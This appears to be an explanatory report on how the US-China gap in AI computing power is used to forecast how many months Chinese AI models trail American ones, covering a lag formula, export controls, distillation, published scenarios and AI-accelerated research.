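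| After 2036 | Chinese factories use domestic EUV machines in volume | SMIC could make much denser chips with fewer steps |

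## How is the gap used to forecast AI capability, and how well does it work?

A simple formula uses the compute gap to forecast how many months Chinese models should trail American ones. It gives about 11 months for a tenfold gap, while most broad tests in 2026 found a lag of four to eight months. Forecasters have predicted fairly well how much computing power China would have, but have been much worse at predicting what Chinese developers would do with it.

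### From a compute gap to a lag in months

Suppose American and Chinese developers use equally good algorithms, and their effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows by the same factor, g, every year. If the Americans have R times as much of it, Chinese developers reach today's American level once their own has grown R-fold. The time this takes is

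lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

If computing power grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the combined annual growth factor, g, is 12. The leading American developers have about ten times the computing power of the leading Chinese ones, so the lag should be ln(10) / ln(12) = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. The true ratio could be anywhere from six to 18, which gives a lag of nine to 14 months.

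That range is narrow because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Doubling the ratio adds only 3.3 months, whether it grows from two to four or from 20 to 40. An error in the ratio therefore changes the forecast little. For the same reason, if Chinese EUV machines one day halved a tenfold gap, the lag of Chinese models would shrink by only 3.3 months.

The growth factor is less certain. *From AGI to ASI* put it at about 11. The *International AI Safety Report* gave fivefold yearly growth in the largest training runs and two- to sixfold progress in algorithms, which multiply to ten- to 30-fold growth. With Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold progress in algorithms, combined growth would be 50-fold. The table shows the lag in months for each combination.

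| Compute gap | 10-fold growth a year | 12-fold | 30-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 (number of chips, end of 2025) | 5.7 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 10 to 1 (leading developers) | 12.0 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 25 to 1 (Nvidia's and Huawei's output) | 16.8 | 15.5 | 11.4 | 9.9 |

Faster growth in effective compute shortens the lag because Chinese developers close the same gap sooner. If effective compute grows 30- to 50-fold a year, a tenfold gap could by itself explain the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek's V4.

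The formula can also convert a lag into a gap in effective compute. At 12-fold annual growth, an eight-month lag implies a gap of 12^(8/12), or about fivefold. Kimi K3's lag of about five months implies a gap of less than threefold.

The formula did better with earlier figures. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. The formula predicts a lag of seven and a half months from that ratio, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025. In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States had seven times China's computing power and a lead of six to nine months. The formula gives a little over nine months. The compute ratio seems to have grown since 2025 while the lag has not, although the estimates of the ratio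 use different methods.

### Why Chinese models are closer than the formula predicts

Ten to one may be the wrong ratio. It compares the average of five companies on each side, but a single company trains each model. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. That ratio would predict a lag of six months, which is in the middle of the measurements.

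The Chinese companies with the most chips have not always made the best models, which weakens this explanation. ByteDance has far more computing power than DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot made the Chinese models that came closest to the leading American ones. Within China, at least, computing power is a poor predictor of which company will be ahead.

A company can also devote a larger share of its chips to training. The compute forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027* assumed that the leading American company would use 40% of its computing power for training runs in 2026 and 28% for serving customers. If a Chinese competitor used 80% for training, a tenfold gap in total computing power would shrink to a fivefold gap in training compute, and the predicted lag would fall to about eight months. Releasing open weights makes this easier, because other companies do some of the serving.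 But 80% is probably too high for a company with many users of its own, because serving them takes many chips.

The formula already assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms, so copying American methods only makes that assumption true. Copying brings the lag below 11 months only if it also saves something else, such as the computing power used on failed experiments. How much it saves is unclear. The *AI 2027* forecast put experiments at only 6% of the leading company's computing power in 2026, while Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies used a third as much for research as for training.

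Distillation can invalidate the formula because it gives a developer some of the results of computation that another company paid for. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire said that K3 often identified itself as Anthropic's Claude and wrote in a similar style. This suggests distillation, but K3 could also have learned the name from the large amount of Claude's text now on the internet. McGuire also cited a White House statement that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, Moonshot had more computing power than a count of chips in China would suggest.

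The last two explanations, familiar tests and late American releases, concern how people measure the lag. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 already reflects unfamiliar tests. Adding six weeks for the delay before American releases would bring it to nine and a half months, close to the predicted 11. The same correction raises K3's lag only to about six and a half months, so measurement alone cannot explain K3's result. Faster growth in effective compute, American chips abroad and distillation could each explain the rest, and the public evidence does not distinguish between them.

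Forecasts depend on how much of China's AI capability is homegrown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), the bloggers tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the homegrown part from the part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models, to work out what would happen if American companies slowed down. If Chinese models were six months behind and American companies stopped improving theirs for six months, Chinese companies would catch up if their progress was entirely homegrown. If half of it depended on new American models, they would still be three months behind.

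### What published forecasts assumed

In a July 2025 essay on why China would not leap ahead, Epoch AI predicted that Chinese hardware would stay at least one generation behind, and that this lag would hold back Chinese developers for the rest of the decade unless export controls eroded or Beijing solved several technical problems in record time. Its evidence included a count of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% of which were trained on Western hardware.

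The hardware forecast has held up so far. Huawei's main AI chip of 2026 has half the peak speed of the chip Nvidia released in 2022, and Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training. Two of the essay's other expectations were less accurate. It suggested that Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory bandwidth as soon as the next generation if recent trends continued, but Nvidia's B300 still has twice the bandwidth of the Ascend 950DT. It also reported that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 AI chips in 2025 and might make fewer. Epoch AI itself later estimated that Huawei made 800,000, helped by its stockpiles of foreign dies and memory.

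The essay did not use any of this to estimate a lag in months. It said that Chinese companies could still train leading models, but at a higher cost, so K3 does not contradict it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. China is the main rival, so its computing power matters to the plot. The numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), and the table compares some of them with later evidence.

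| Dean's assumption | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The world has 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | American suppliers sold about 20 million from 2022 to 2025 |
| The world makes 25 million in 2026 | Nvidia alone will make about 23 million |
| Chinese chips are about three years behind Nvidia's | By peak speed, Huawei's 2026 chip is more than four years behind |
| China keeps about 12% of the world's AI computing power | About 11.5%, measured by the power the chips use |

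The 11.5% figure is an Epoch AI estimate cited in the *Compute Forecast* for another scenario, Europe 2031. Measuring by electricity overstates China's computing capacity, because its chips do less computation for the same power.

Dean's assumption that China's share stays constant may not hold. If China had 11.5% of 20 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, it had 2.3 million. It may acquire about 1.1 million more during the year, while Nvidia makes 23 million. China's share would then fall to about 8%, not counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Dean expected smuggling and weak enforcement to keep the share up, but the American rules of November 2026 make both diversion and foreign rentals harder.

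*AI 2027* also assumed that China would pool its computing power. In Dean's forecast, the share of the world's computing power that China uses for advanced AI grows from 2% to 12%, mostly because China moves existing chips to that work and unites its efforts. The leading American company has up to 20%. By the formula, a unified Chinese project would be only two and a half months behind. If four companies split the same chips equally, each would be about nine months behind. At the end of 2026, China still has several competing developers, so this assumption has not come true.

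Europe 2031 builds on Dean's work and forecasts that China's share will rise to about 15% by 2031. The AI Futures Project's own later figures are similar, with the American share falling from 87% in 2026 to 84% by the end of the decade and the Chinese share growing from 11% to nearly 16%. Under the formula, these shares imply a lag that shrinks from ten months to eight.

For China's share of all chips to rise to 16%, its share of new chips would have to exceed 16% for at least part of the period. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's projections for Huawei. Even in the optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 is only 3% to 4% of Nvidia's if Nvidia grows as projected. China would therefore need large imports, many more rented chips or a sharp slowdown at Nvidia. Domestic EUV machines are unlikely to be ready in time to make up the shortfall.

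Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 that depend mainly on whether China can get American computing power. In the worse one, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI "on the back of American compute". Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and favours strict export controls. The scenarios are also harder to check than a numerical forecast.

Other forecasters predict the outcome directly, without modeling computing power. The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicted that a Chinese laboratory would take first place on a major ranking of AI models. To count, the ranking has to cover broad ability, and the lead has to survive routine updates. When the page was last updated, Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, but none had taken first place. Neither K3 nor K3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's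 index either. Taking first place is a demanding test of whether China has caught up, but it doesn't test the compute forecast well, because a well-timed release could put a Chinese model first for a few weeks even if the average lag stayed at several months.

### Did Chinese models fall further behind?

Supporters of the chip controls have argued that the capability gap should widen as the controls take effect. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to refute this in January 2025. The State of AI Report recounts DeepSeek's own results, in which R1 beat OpenAI's o1 by 79.8% to 79.2% on a mathematics competition and by 49.2% to 48.9% on a software engineering test.

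The event looks less dramatic on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a broader measure, and the gap then widens slowly. The table uses the latest index scores to compare some of the Chinese models that set a new Chinese record with the best American model on the market that day. The last column converts points to months at 14 points a year, the rate at which the best score has risen since September 2024.

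| Chinese model | Released | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

From mid-2025 to May 2026 the gap roughly tripled, as supporters of the controls had expected. K3 then narrowed it by more than a third in two months. Each score has a margin of error of about two points or more, so the small changes mean little, but the growth between July 2025 and May 2026 is probably real. All these figures make China look somewhat closer than it usually is, because they measure the gap on the day each Chinese model is released, when it is smallest.

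Even at its widest, the gap was smaller than the formula predicts. With 12-fold growth in effective compute, a tenfold gap should correspond to about 13 points on this scale.

Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap as a percentage difference in performance. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Neither this figure nor Stanford's earlier 2.7% can be used to test a forecast expressed in months.

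McGuire concluded from K3 that China was "not falling further behind" and was staying six to eight months back, but only by relying more on American technology. On this reading, the forecasters were right that Chinese developers needed American chips but overestimated how well the controls would keep those chips from them. Their forecast still failed, because predicting the controls' effect meant predicting how well they would work.

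A country that stops receiving chips can keep using the ones it has for years, but this delays the effect only briefly because the world's stock grows so fast. If the stock grows 2.25-fold a year, as Dean assumed, chips less than a year old provide more than half of the world's AI computing power. If a country received no new chips for a year, its disadvantage would grow 2.25-fold, and the formula would add about four months to its lag.

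A complete cut-off would have widened the gap about 25-fold in four years. Nothing like that happened after 2022, because Chinese companies kept buying weakened Nvidia chips, rented better ones abroad and used up stockpiles. The first few years of the controls are therefore weak evidence of what a real shortage would do.

The end of 2026 is a better starting point, because Nvidia has stopped its licensed shipments and the United States now restricts overseas rentals. If Chinese developers lost all their foreign computing power, the ratio would rise from about ten to 16, and the formula would add a little over two months, lengthening K3's lag from about five months to seven. For the lag to reach the nine months in Ahmed's forecast, Chinese companies would probably also have to lose much of what they gain from distillation or go several months without a major release.

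This should be testable by late 2027. If Chinese developers lose their foreign chips and their models are still only five months behind on the same tests, computing power matters less to the lag than the formula assumes. If they keep the chips through new licences or proxies, that assumption will remain untested.

### How faster AI research could make the lag grow

The formula assumes that both sides improve their algorithms at the same speed. That may stop being true as AI takes over more of the research, because the company with more chips can then run more automated researchers as well as more experiments.

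A model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows why. It treats progress in algorithms as the product of two inputs:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If two companies have equally good human researchers but one has ten times the computing power, that company improves its algorithms 10^0.45, or 2.8, times as fast. If AI does nearly all the work instead, and both companies' AI researchers are equally able, the company with more computing power can run ten times as many of them. It then has ten times as much of both inputs, researchers and computing power, and progresses ten times as fast. Parrack's estimate is more modest. He thinks one leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold computing advantage over a Chinese one might make its research about 1.9 times as fast, because many researchers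 working side by side get in each other's way or wait for the same results.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear criteria for success. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models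 About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how large a boost to Anthropic's research labour this would require. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs, so if algorithms alone caused the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress through labour alone takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore puts the necessary boost at around tenfold, close to the 12-fold boost that Anthropic's staff informally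 report.

The effect on China's lag depends on how quickly the new methods spread. Suppose Chinese models start 11 months behind, with a tenfold gap and 12-fold yearly growth. AI then doubles the pace of American progress in algorithms, so American algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, while computing power keeps growing fourfold a year in both countries.

| Chinese progress in algorithms | Lag after one year | Lag after two years | Gap in effective compute after two years |
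|---|---|---|---|
| No faster than before | 11 months | 15 months | 90-fold |
| Speeds up half as much | 10 months | 11 months | 30-fold |
| Speeds up equally | 8 months | 8 months | 10-fold |

The first row is the case that worries Beijing and encourages supporters of the controls. Even there, the lag hardly changes in the first year, although the gap in effective compute triples. American progress is so fast that the larger gap still equals about 11 months, so the lag in months alone doesn't show the change. In the last row the lag shrinks because Chinese developers copy everything and make the same progress in less time.

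The middle row seems the most likely, at least for now. Chinese companies have their own coding models, and their researchers can use some American ones. But American companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, and Chinese companies have fewer chips to run any model on. The first row could be worse than it looks, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, in which case even a few months' lead could matter more than any lead so far.

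There are good reasons to doubt that research has accelerated this much. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Faster gains on tasks with clear answers also may not carry over to messier work.

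The acceleration is harder to see in released models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at these models could see steady progress apart from one jump, at Mythos. He finds the acceleration convincing once Anthropic's internal models are included, but outsiders cannot test those models.

Tadepalli is more doubtful about what caused the acceleration than about whether it happened. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Allowing for that growth in research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If much of the acceleration came from more chips, Chinese developers would find it even harder to match because they are short of chips.

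### What the compute gap predicts well, and what it predicts badly

The gap is most reliable for forecasting how much AI each country can run, which is nearly proportional to its computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power and concludes that, with equally good models, it could deploy about nine times as many AI workers. If China used half its computing power for research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else, or 14 times as much if four American laboratories each matched it. The shortages that followed K3's release, the rationing at Z.ai and the rising price of Huawei's chips are the kinds of effects we would expect from a large compute gap.

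It is also a reasonable guide to who can run the large experiments that lead to new methods, although there is little direct evidence for this.

Forecasting when a Chinese model will match a particular American one is much harder. The lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio in computing power, so even a large difference adds only a few months. Distillation, release dates and the choice of test can each change the result by as much. The length of the lag is therefore poor evidence of whether the controls have worked.

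The gap is least useful for predicting how widely people and companies will use AI. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion over three years. But as Brookings points out, Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry care more about efficient models and getting businesses to adopt them than about building the most capable system first. A small model that inspects a factory's products needs very few chips.
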